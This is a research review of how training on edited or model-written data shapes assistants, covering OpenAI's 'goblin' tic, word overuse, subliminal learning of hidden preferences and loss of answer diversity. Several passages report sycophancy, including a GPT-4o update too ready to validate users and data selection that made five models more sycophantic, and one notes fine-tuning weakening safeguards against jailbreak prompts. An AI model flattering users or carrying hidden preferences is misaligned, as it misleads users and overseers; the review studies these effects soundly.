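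The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, asked for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

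The prompt explained only part of this. Mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the model's responses to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

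OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. The reward favoured playful responses, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. Some of its responses became SFT examples, and training on them made the words even more likely. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

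OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

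### What the case leaves open

The increase in GPT-5.5 is the best sign that the habit returned through the data, because no Nerdy prompt could have caused it. But the faulty reward may still have been in use when GPT-5.5 began training. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have had to train a version without the goblin examples, and it doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report how many examples there were or whether people had edited any of them.

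In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that SFT can spread such a habit without any reward. They had a language model answer a wide range of user questions and include the word "goblin" in every answer, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on the answers. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the fine-tuned models also used the word widely under other prompts. When they were trained with some of the more unusual prompts, they mostly used it only under the training prompt.

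Zhao and colleagues found the same tendency in three other behaviours, including flattery. The closer a training prompt kept the model's internal state to its default, the further the behaviour spread. Demonstrations for a general assistant usually come with ordinary prompts, so habits left in edited drafts would probably spread too. But every example in this experiment contained a goblin, and far fewer examples in a real dataset would.

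### Why an editor wouldn't notice

OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming, so an editor who sees one has no reason to delete it.

Suppose a model uses a creature metaphor in one response out of 500, and people writing from scratch do so in one out of 10,000. An editor who works through 200 drafts has a 67% chance of seeing none and a 94% chance of seeing at most one. But 100,000 drafts would contain about 200, compared with 10 in the same number of human answers. If editors deleted 23% of them, the share of em dashes that people removed in Baumler and colleagues' study, 154 would remain. The edited data would still contain 15 times as many creature metaphors as human writing, even though no editor had made an obvious mistake.

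The excess shows only in counts over many responses, and a count needs something to compare it with. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the passage needs. Identifying one therefore takes repeated observations in comparable contexts, and they suggest two measures:

incidence = responses that contain the expression ÷ all responses

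unwarranted incidence = responses with at least one unnecessary use ÷ all responses

The first measure could make both a frog in a biology lesson and a goblin in a tax question look like tics. The second would distinguish between them, but it requires people to read the passages.

Counting also finds only what someone has thought to count. OpenAI's first check included goblins because one researcher had happened to notice a few. A company can avoid relying on luck by comparing the frequency of every word in two collections of text.

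### "Delve", "underscore" and human feedback

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigates why chatbots overuse words like "delve". It compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one that had only gone through pretraining and the finished assistant. Each version continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, starting from the halfway point.

The assistant used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the pretrained model. "Nuanced" had the largest proportional increase, from 0.6 to 51 per million, but 0.6 per million is about one use in the whole collection, so the exact ratio means little. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The method also flagged "radar", because a few abstracts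 were about radar.

The comparison can't show which part of the assistant's training was responsible. An earlier paper by Juzek and Ward, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), lists several candidates, including the choice of algorithm, sampling settings and human feedback. In the newer study they tested human feedback. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters there. The participants chose between two abstracts generated from the same keywords, one containing many more of the words the assistant favoured.

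After Juzek and Ward excluded inattentive participants, the remaining participants preferred the wordier-sounding version in 52.4% of 4,039 choices. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent when each person judged up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for repeated judgements, but tested its estimate against 0% instead of 50%. Tested against 50%, the same estimate gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the preference could easily be due to chance.

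Juzek and Ward argue that a preference this slight can still become entrenched when a developer trains on a very large number of judgements. People also seem to turn against a word once they recognise it as a chatbot word. Versions containing "nuanced" won only 46.6% of the time, though the researchers noticed this only afterwards. They had already removed versions with the best-known chatbot words, so the experiment didn't test the appeal of "delve".

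If raters do like these words, editing is a poor way to remove them. Developers may hire the same kind of people to edit drafts as to rate them, and editors are unlikely to delete words that they think improve a text.

### Other developers

Wu and colleagues also reviewed what eight developers had published up to October 2026. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too ready to validate users, a problem its standard evaluations had missed. Anthropic addressed complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing in Claude Opus 5.5. Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after its launch because the model kept repeating identical tool calls (requests to outside software).

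As the review describes them, none of these cases shows that a habit came from reused training data. Some users blamed the odd wording of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on training with other models' output, but Wu and colleagues treat this as speculation. OpenAI's goblin account is much more specific, but it doesn't measure how much the reused data contributed.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A company can at least search its data for goblins. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that model-written data can also pass on a preference it never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

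1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, such as pandas.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers, and a filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of these lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model often names its teacher's favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training. The reproduction found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. For elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen's preference fell instead of rising.

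*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that teacher and student generally need to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The prompt about pandas has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student with the same base model can match those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the love of pandas. Drafts may well come from a model that shares the student's base, since a company can use its current assistant to write drafts and then fine-tune the same base model on them.

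As with the goblins, much of the signal seems to lie in frequencies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes synthetic lists that preserved how often the teacher had started with each number but not its sequences. Training small models on these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. Single lists are much less informative. Given one list from a teacher with a preference and one from a teacher without, van der Weijden and colleagues' classifier would have told them apart only 53% of the time.

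### Would hidden preferences survive editing?

In the closest test, Gisler and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on these paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The effect was about as large when the sentences insulted the animal, at 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles.

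This is almost the reverse of editing a draft, because the content came from elsewhere and the model with the preference chose the final wording. It suggests that correcting a draft's facts or opinions wouldn't remove a hidden preference if the model's wording stayed. Editors do change wording but leave much of the model's style in place.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tried paraphrasing as a remedy in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, but the preference still passed to the student in many cases. They paraphrased the prompts, not the responses, so this isn't a test of editing either. Penalising the student for moving away from its original behaviour early in training worked better. On maths data, it cut the average increase in the target animals' probability from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, with nearly the same gain in maths. This method couldn't remove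 a habit the student already had.

Editing would probably weaken the transfer in proportion to how much text it replaced. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), students picked up less of the teacher's preference as neutral lists replaced more of its lists. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites evidence that the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Editors can't see which positions these are, so if they rewrote 30% of the text, about 70% of those positions would remain unchanged.

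The effect may also be too fragile to matter much for real assistants. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% to 20% under two others. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports a stronger effect from training only the model's embeddings, without LoRA.

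Preferences can also enter through the choice of data. The same paper describes selecting 25,000 pairs of responses from 740,000. The selection favoured pairs where prompting a scoring model to be sycophantic increased its preference for the chosen response. Training on these pairs made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the scoring model, so a preference can pass between models that don't share a base model.

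Editing drafts can't block a habit that a model learns from a reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model picked up a preference from another model's scores without training on any text the other model had written. OpenAI's models' habit of mentioning goblins also began with a reward, and deleting every mention from the drafts would have left that reward in place.

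## Does narrower training data make an assistant worse?

Narrower training data makes an assistant worse at tasks where people need several different answers, such as brainstorming. It does less harm, and may help, where one reliable answer is enough. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the experiments trained models on other models' text or on public instruction datasets, not on drafts that people had edited.

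A dataset can be narrow because it has few kinds of prompt, similar responses to each prompt, or a single writing style. Editing drafts doesn't change the prompts, so it can narrow only the responses or the style. If a model gets worse after training only on maths problems, that is therefore weak evidence against editing drafts.

### Stories and brainstorming

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the pretrained model and from two finished assistants. By Vendi Score, the pretrained model's stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, and the assistants' were about as varied as 2.6. But a language model acting as judge preferred the assistants' stories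 more than 97% of the time.

An assistant trained on narrower data gives each user a better story, but its stories are more alike across users. Doshi and Hauser found the same trade-off when people wrote stories using ideas from GPT-4. Someone who wants one bedtime story benefits, but someone who wants ten premises for a novel needs them to differ.

The assistants' vocabulary didn't narrow. In the reasoning assistant's stories, a length-adjusted count of unique word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

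A model can learn to write better stories without losing so much diversity. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. The quality of a Mistral model's short stories rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, but their Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts repeat one another, rose from 11.4 to 22.5. They also trained on the same data with a loss function that puts more weight on underrepresented tokens and makes the model less overconfident. With this loss function, quality was 4.6 and Self-BLEU was 12.7. It also produced more distinct answers on NoveltyBench, so the gain in diversity wasn't only in wording.

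Narrower training data most harms people who have already tried the obvious answer. Suppose a model recommends a polite note about a barking dog 70% of the time, and someone who has already left a note asks in five separate conversations. The chance that every answer recommends a note is 17% (0.7⁵). If narrower training raises that 70% to 90%, the chance rises to 59% (0.9⁵).

Some warnings about creativity go further than the evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* presents the similarity of models' answers as a long-term threat to human creativity. Its baseline for that similarity was responses to unrelated prompts, but two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) concludes that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains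 after accounting for that effect. It also reports that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more varied, so users can recover some of the lost variety if they know to ask for it.

### Questions on which people disagree

On PRISM, a test with contested topics, Olmo's reasoning assistant lost 78% of the pretrained model's diversity of meaning, one of its largest losses on the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues blame its SFT data, about 2.3 million responses written by only two models. They think those responses couldn't represent the range of views that such questions need.

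SFT on this data removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over all tasks. A second assistant, trained on a broader mix of sources, was 38% less diverse than the pretrained model after SFT. The comparison isn't clean because the second assistant started from the first one's SFT version, so the broader data was partly restoring diversity that the first assistant had already lost. But it suggests that training on similar responses can make a model less diverse, which is the risk when one or two models write all the drafts.

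The advantage of the broader data didn't last. After preference training and reinforcement learning, the first assistant kept 38% of the original diversity and the second kept 34%. A company that preserves variety in its demonstrations could therefore lose it in later training.

A loss of variety between answers matters less if each answer covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared a pretrained Llama 2 model with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The chat model's answers to the same question had more of their words in common (0.36, against 0.17 for the pretrained model), but they were also about 11 times as long, and many more of them presented both sides.

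Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers several. They also had GPT-4 check what the chat model's answers to 50 open-ended questions left out. When a pretrained model's answer contained something the chat model's answers lacked, the pretrained model's answer was usually unhelpful.

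An answer that suggests a note, a chat, a call to the council and an evening dog walk may well be more useful than an answer that suggests only one of them. But if everyone gets the same four suggestions, no one sees any others. A fuller answer also doesn't help someone who asks for a single recommendation. GPT-4 judged which answers were helpful, and its standard for a good answer may have been close to the chat model's.

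### Users far from the model's default

Narrowing could do the most harm to people whose circumstances are rare in the data, though none of these experiments compared users by language or culture. Agarwal and colleagues studied Indian and American writers using suggestions, not the effects of training.

Klypa and Cherednichenko's results suggest one plausible cause, which is that SFT neglects uncommon patterns. Karouzos and colleagues also cite work in which training with a single reward made majority preferences dominate almost completely.

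An average rating can hide this kind of harm. Suppose 5% of users live in buildings where the caretaker deals with noise, and the assistant stops suggesting that they speak to the caretaker. If their average rating of its answers falls from 4 to 2 out of 5, the overall average falls by only 0.1, which improvements for everyone else could easily offset.

### Generating data and simulating people

Some tasks require varied answers. A researcher who uses a model to simulate people, for example, needs the whole range of opinion in the right proportions, not the most likely opinion each time.

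Suppose 60% of residents would welcome a polite note about their dog and 40% would resent it. If a model plays the resident and welcomes the note 95% of the time, a simulated survey of 1,000 people will show about 950 welcoming it, when the true figure is 600. Simulating 10,000 people won't correct this, because the error comes from the model's skewed responses, not from a small sample.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, cite work suggesting that models may not reflect the diversity of whole populations. Their own experiments involve generating programs that could serve as synthetic training data. Duplicate programs waste computing power, and small models produced the most unique programs for their size. For a fixed budget, many samples from a small model may therefore give more variety than a few from a large one. But the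 team took only 32 samples per task, and with more, a small model might run out of new programs sooner than a large one.

### When repeated attempts help

In maths and programming, software can often check an answer, so a developer can sample several attempts and keep one that works. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

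pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while a narrower model always solves the same 60 and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the narrower model solves 60% and the more varied model solves 50% on average. With five attempts, the narrower model still solves 60%, but the more varied model solves about 97%.

The benefit of a model with more varied answers depends on being able to recognise the right one. A user who gets one answer and can't check it should prefer the narrower model.

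*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) shows how SFT can reduce the benefit of extra attempts. In its experiments, Gemma-2-2B generated 100 solutions to each school maths problem at different points in SFT. As training went on, the model gave fewer different answers, used fewer different sequences of arithmetic operations, and explained its solutions in more similar ways. It eventually put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning.

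Klypa and Cherednichenko tested whether a more varied model would do better. They fine-tuned maths models with the ordinary loss and with their own, then compared the average success of single attempts with the share of problems that at least one attempt solved:

| Test of Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | Single attempts: ordinary loss | Single attempts: new loss | At least one right: ordinary loss | At least one right: new loss |
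|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.2% | 53.8% | 84.8% | 86.0% |
| MinervaMath | 15.1% | 14.7% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| GSM8K | 60.1% | 46.8% | 81.7% | 88.0% |

With the new loss, the model solved many more MinervaMath problems when given several attempts, and its accuracy on single attempts barely fell. On GSM8K, single attempts became much less reliable, so whether the loss made the model better or worse there depends on how many attempts its users can make and check.

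*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of diversity from reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning improved single attempts, it generally improved pass@5 and pass@10 too. But one of the starting models had already learned to reason through SFT on another model's output. The result suggests that reinforcement learning needn't narrow a model further, but it doesn't show how much SFT had already narrowed it.

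Variety also adds little when problems are easy. All the Olmo models solved between 94% and 97% of GSM8K problems in at least one of 16 attempts. They differed mainly in how often a single attempt was right, which was 93% for the reasoning assistant and 56% for the pretrained model.

### Reinforcement learning after SFT

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. In a common version, the developer scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the relative scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

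Suppose one approach to a hard problem works, and the model tries it 2% of the time. A group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including it. If SFT reduces that rate to 0.2%, the chance falls to 3%, and the model would need about nine times as many groups to find the approach as often.

*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) tested a version of SFT that encourages variety where several next tokens would be reasonable. After reinforcement learning, it beat ordinary SFT on eight maths tests by an average of 2.06 points for a Llama model and 1.20 points for a Qwen model. These modest gains came from a different loss function, not more varied data. Klypa and Cherednichenko still consider it an open question how their own method affects later reinforcement learning.

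If variety matters for later training, single-attempt scores are a poor guide for choosing which SFT model to train further. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examines pass@64 as an alternative predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. A company comparing edited drafts with answers written from scratch could likewise measure pass@k after SFT, since a model trained on edited drafts might score higher on single attempts even if it had fewer approaches to try.

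### How much of the loss is better quality?

Mistakes can make a model look more varied, so Shypula and colleagues count only useful variety. They had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, and treated a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if they gave different results:

effective diversity = number of different valid programs ÷ number of programs sampled

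Suppose a pretrained model and an assistant each write 32 programs, and the score is the fraction that are both valid and distinct. The pretrained model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and scores 0.25. The assistant writes 28 valid programs, but only 14 are different, so it scores 0.44. The assistant is more useful even though half its valid programs are duplicates.

In the real experiment, every type of assistant training raised effective diversity compared with the pretrained models. Models also trained on preferences scored higher than those trained only with SFT. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates, but they still scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

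This advantage may not hold for larger samples. If the assistant in the example could write only 15 different programs, the pretrained model might keep producing new ones after the assistant had run out. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study in which pretrained models overtook models trained with reinforcement learning when both were given enough attempts.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the fall in diversity came from fewer wrong answers and how much from less variety among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall remained on a set of short programming tasks and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. So better quality explains much of the loss on some tasks but little of it on others.

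For edited drafts, the same check would mean comparing only the responses that independent readers consider good.

### Staying close to the model's own answers

The best argument for training on edited drafts is that they may teach a model something new while disrupting less of what it can already do. Text sampled from the model being trained, called on-policy data, is likely under that model. A lightly corrected draft is nearly on-policy if the same model wrote it.

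Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, ran an experiment close to draft editing, with GPT-4 as the editor. A Mistral model first answered each question in a training set. GPT-4 then copied the correct parts and changed as little as possible to fix the rest. The team fine-tuned Mistral on these corrected drafts and compared the result with training on people's answers or on GPT-4's own:

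| Training answers | GSM8K (maths) | Algebra | ECQA (common sense) | MBPP (code) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Mistral's drafts, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% | 35.4% | 40.9% |

The corrected drafts did better than people's answers on all five tests and better than GPT-4's own answers on two, even though GPT-4 sometimes failed to fix an error.

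Training on people's answers also damaged other skills. Training Mistral on human algebra solutions lowered its score on the GSM8K word problems from 41.3% to 26.4%, while training it on GPT-4's solutions instead raised the score to 55.3%.

Ren and colleagues think a model learns better from wording to which it already assigns high probability. To test this, they had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by how probable they were under Mistral. Training on the more probable versions gave a score of 30.3% on algebra, and training on the less probable ones gave 23.1%. The content was meant to be the same in both sets, so the result supports using familiar wording but not giving everyone the same advice.

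The experiment also tested only one attempt per question, on tasks with checkable answers. A model trained on corrected drafts might do worse over several attempts or on questions with many good answers.

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse process, in which the model rewrites an existing answer. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat a question and a reference answer, had it write the answer in its own words, and then trained it on the result. Fine-tuning on the original answers in Dolly, a human-written dataset, lowered the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 66% to 22%, while fine-tuning on the rewritten answers lowered it only to 62%. Its rate of safe responses to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards fell from 89% to 27% with the originals and to 73% with the rewrites.

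These tests don't measure how varied the answers remained. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, models that revised students' essays pushed them all in the same direction, so rewriting human demonstrations may preserve a model's skills but reduce the variety found in people's writing.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for the lost skills. They found that a model forgets more when its answers on the new task move further from its old ones. They measure the distance with KL divergence:

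distance = sum of old probability × log(old probability ÷ new probability)

This distance predicted forgetting well in a small image classifier (R² = 0.96) and fairly well in language models (R² = 0.71). R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the prediction explains.

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT because it stayed closer to the original model. But in the image experiment, where the correct labels that required the smallest change to the model could be calculated, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting. An editor who corrects only what is wrong in a model's draft may limit forgetting in a similar way.

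Narrow data isn't necessarily safer, because almost eliminating a rare answer can move a model further than making it common. The model in the example recommends the note, the chat and the dog walk with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If people always pick the more conventional of two drafts, the probabilities become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, a distance of 0.24 from the original. If editors instead turn some of the notes into dog walks, so that the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is only 0.13.

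Drafts can also stop being on-policy. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found severe forgetting after SFT on answers that came only from the initial model. In the idealised calculation for raw drafts, such training changes nothing on average, so the forgetting must come from something the calculation leaves out, such as selection or many passes over the same answers. Using data generated later in training reduced the forgetting. Drafts from last year's assistant may therefore do little to protect a new model from forgetting.

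### Facts the model doesn't know

Edited drafts might also reduce hallucination, where a model states false claims as facts. A person writing from scratch may include a fact that the model has never learned. Training on that fact could teach the model to answer confidently whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used short factual questions to test how learning new facts affects a model's accuracy. They classed a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2-S never produced it in 170 answers, then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and once it had learned them, it answered other factual questions less accurately. The team estimated that fully learning a dataset of half unknown and half known facts would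 lower accuracy by about 4 points through the unknown half and raise it by nearly as much through the known half.

Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes over the data.

Training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right at temperature 0. This is a reason not to limit demonstrations to answers the model reliably gets right.

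Whether the model's own text solves the problem is less clear. *FLAME* (2024) reports fewer hallucinations after training a pretrained model on a selected subset of its own responses. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found no such benefit when they trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a crowd-written dataset. They then asked it about 500 people, places and other subjects:

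| Training answers to factual prompts | Factuality score | Refusals | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 74.4 | 2 | 8,059 |
| Written by the pretrained model | 74.4 | 6 | 7,882 |
| Written by the pretrained model, with unsupported claims removed | 78.3 | 1 | 7,842 |
| Written by people, with claims the model couldn't recall removed | 84.1 | 55 | 6,157 |

The method in the third row is the closest to an editor checking a draft and deleting what is false, though software did the checking and rewriting. It improved factuality a little, while unchecked drafts didn't help.

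The best score came from human answers, so a company doesn't need model drafts to get this benefit. It can let people write freely and then remove what the model can't recall. However, the model also refused more questions and made fewer correct claims overall. The score counts each refusal as fully correct, but the share of correct claims in the remaining answers also rose, from 77% to 84%.

An editor can also introduce facts the model doesn't know. When *LaMDA*'s annotators looked up a claim and added what they found, they improved the text but may have trained the model to state something it couldn't recall without a search tool.

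### Does a uniform style help?

Some uniformity of style is useful. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) found that when training examples were of similar quality, those with a more consistent style produced better models. In the best case, training on the most consistent 0.7% of a dataset matched or beat training on all of it in tests of coding and open-ended questions.

The paper's definition of style includes both a response's linguistic form and how surprising the response is given its instruction. Selecting for both could remove unusual ideas along with unusual phrasing. A company could want all its demonstrations to be clear and direct but not want them all to recommend a polite note.

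### The answer by task

The last column gives the closest evidence for each use.

| Use | Likely effect of more similar responses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One story or letter | Little harm to the person who asks, but different people get similar texts | Assistants trained mostly on model-written data |
| Brainstorming | Harmful, especially after the obvious ideas have failed | Co-writing experiments and fine-tuning on instruction data |
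| Contested questions | Harmful if each answer gives one view, less so if it gives several | Model-written data and finished chat models |
| Uncommon languages or cultures | Probably harmful, and easy to miss in an average | No direct test |
| Simulating people or generating data | Harmful if the mix of answers matters | Comparisons of finished models |
| Maths and code, one attempt | Often harmless, and corrected drafts may help | Ren and colleagues, with GPT-4 as editor |
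| Maths and code, many attempts or later reinforcement learning | Probably harmful on hard problems | Longer SFT and different loss functions |
| Factual questions | Helpful if the editing removes false claims | Becker and colleagues, with software as editor |

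## Which ways of working keep the data varied?

Edited data will probably stay more varied if people decide what a response should recommend before they see a model's draft. It may also help to give them different drafts, pay them for originality and have them write some responses without a draft. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on stories, essays and short texts for training classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. None of these experiments trained an assistant on the resulting text.

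### One human role in an automated chain

Li and colleagues tested where in the writing process a person adds the most variety. Each story in their experiment went through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person did each step in one group, and GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did every step in another. In each of the other four groups, people took one role and the model did the rest. The 333 participants contributed to 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately.

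On the team's embedding measure of diversity, all-human chains scored 0.53 and all-AI chains 0.19. With people in only one role, the final stories scored:

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revised the stories | 0.40 |
| Planned them | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft from the model's plan | 0.28 |
| Reviewed the drafts, leaving the revising to the model | 0.21 |

A human plan closed about half the gap between all-AI and all-human chains. Reviewing made no reliable difference, mainly because the model's revisions rarely followed the reviewers' advice.

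Raters gave all-AI stories an average of 5.10 for creativity and all-human stories 4.35, on a scale from 1 to 7. Li and colleagues conclude that human planning kept creativity near the all-AI level and human revising lowered it. Stories that people revised had the lowest average of the four groups, at 4.54. But the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons, so the loss of creativity from revising is less certain than the gain in diversity.

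The model also preserved people's ideas better when they came from a plan than when they came from a draft. First drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had planned them or written them. Over two rounds of AI revision, diversity fell by 0.04 in the chains that started from a human plan and by 0.076 in those with a human draft. The model changed the wording but kept most of what people had planned.

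Li and colleagues gave revisers much more reason to change the plot than an annotator has when correcting a draft in place. This may explain why their result for revising differs from the finding that editors mostly keep a draft's ideas. They told revisers to make the story as creative as possible and to add ideas of their own. Two people revised each story, one after the other. The rules banned pasting, so if the text box started empty, revisers had to retype any passage they wanted to keep.

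The experiment was small, with 22 to 24 complete chains for each human role across four writing prompts. The model also ran at temperature 0.5 with a fixed random seed, which may have made its stories unusually alike. Li and colleagues therefore reran the all-AI chains at temperature 1 with new seeds, and tried giving each step a different persona. Both changes made the stories more diverse, but still less diverse than those from the all-human chains.

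### Outlining before the draft

To use this result, a company could ask an annotator to write a line or two before showing her any model text. For the question about the barking dog, she might write, "Offer to walk the dog in the evening, because the owner may work nights." The model would turn this into a draft for her to correct.

The model's bias toward polite notes then doesn't influence her recommendation. In the earlier calculation, that would cut agreement between annotators from 45% to 10%.

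Outlining could also change what the model learns, because a draft written from her outline isn't a sample of how the model would normally answer the question. If the company leaves the outline out of the training prompt, the model learns to suggest the evening walk to someone who only mentions the dog. Annotation-anchored training also separates the choice of ideas from the wording, but does so during training.

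An outline won't remove the model's verbal habits, because the wording would still come mostly from the model. Annotators would also need more time than for ordinary editing. They would have to check that the draft follows the outline, because a model may add its usual advice to theirs.

Having people write an outline first doesn't help much to keep their work varied if they can then abandon it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* describes an experiment in which everyone had up to five minutes to outline a story before some participants got access to GPT-5 mini. Of those with access, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft, and on most embedding measures their finished stories were more alike than those of people who wrote alone. Participants could use the assistant however they liked, so its drafts didn't have to follow their outlines. A company that wants drafts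 to follow the outline would need to put it in the model's instructions.

Li and colleagues tested one human role at a time. An annotator who outlines a response and then edits the draft has two roles, and the combined gain may not equal the sum of the gains from planning and revising separately.

### Handing out different drafts

A company can also get more variety by taking drafts from several models, or from one model with several prompts. The benefit depends on which editors get which drafts, because like-minded editors who choose from the same few drafts would remove most of the rare answers again.

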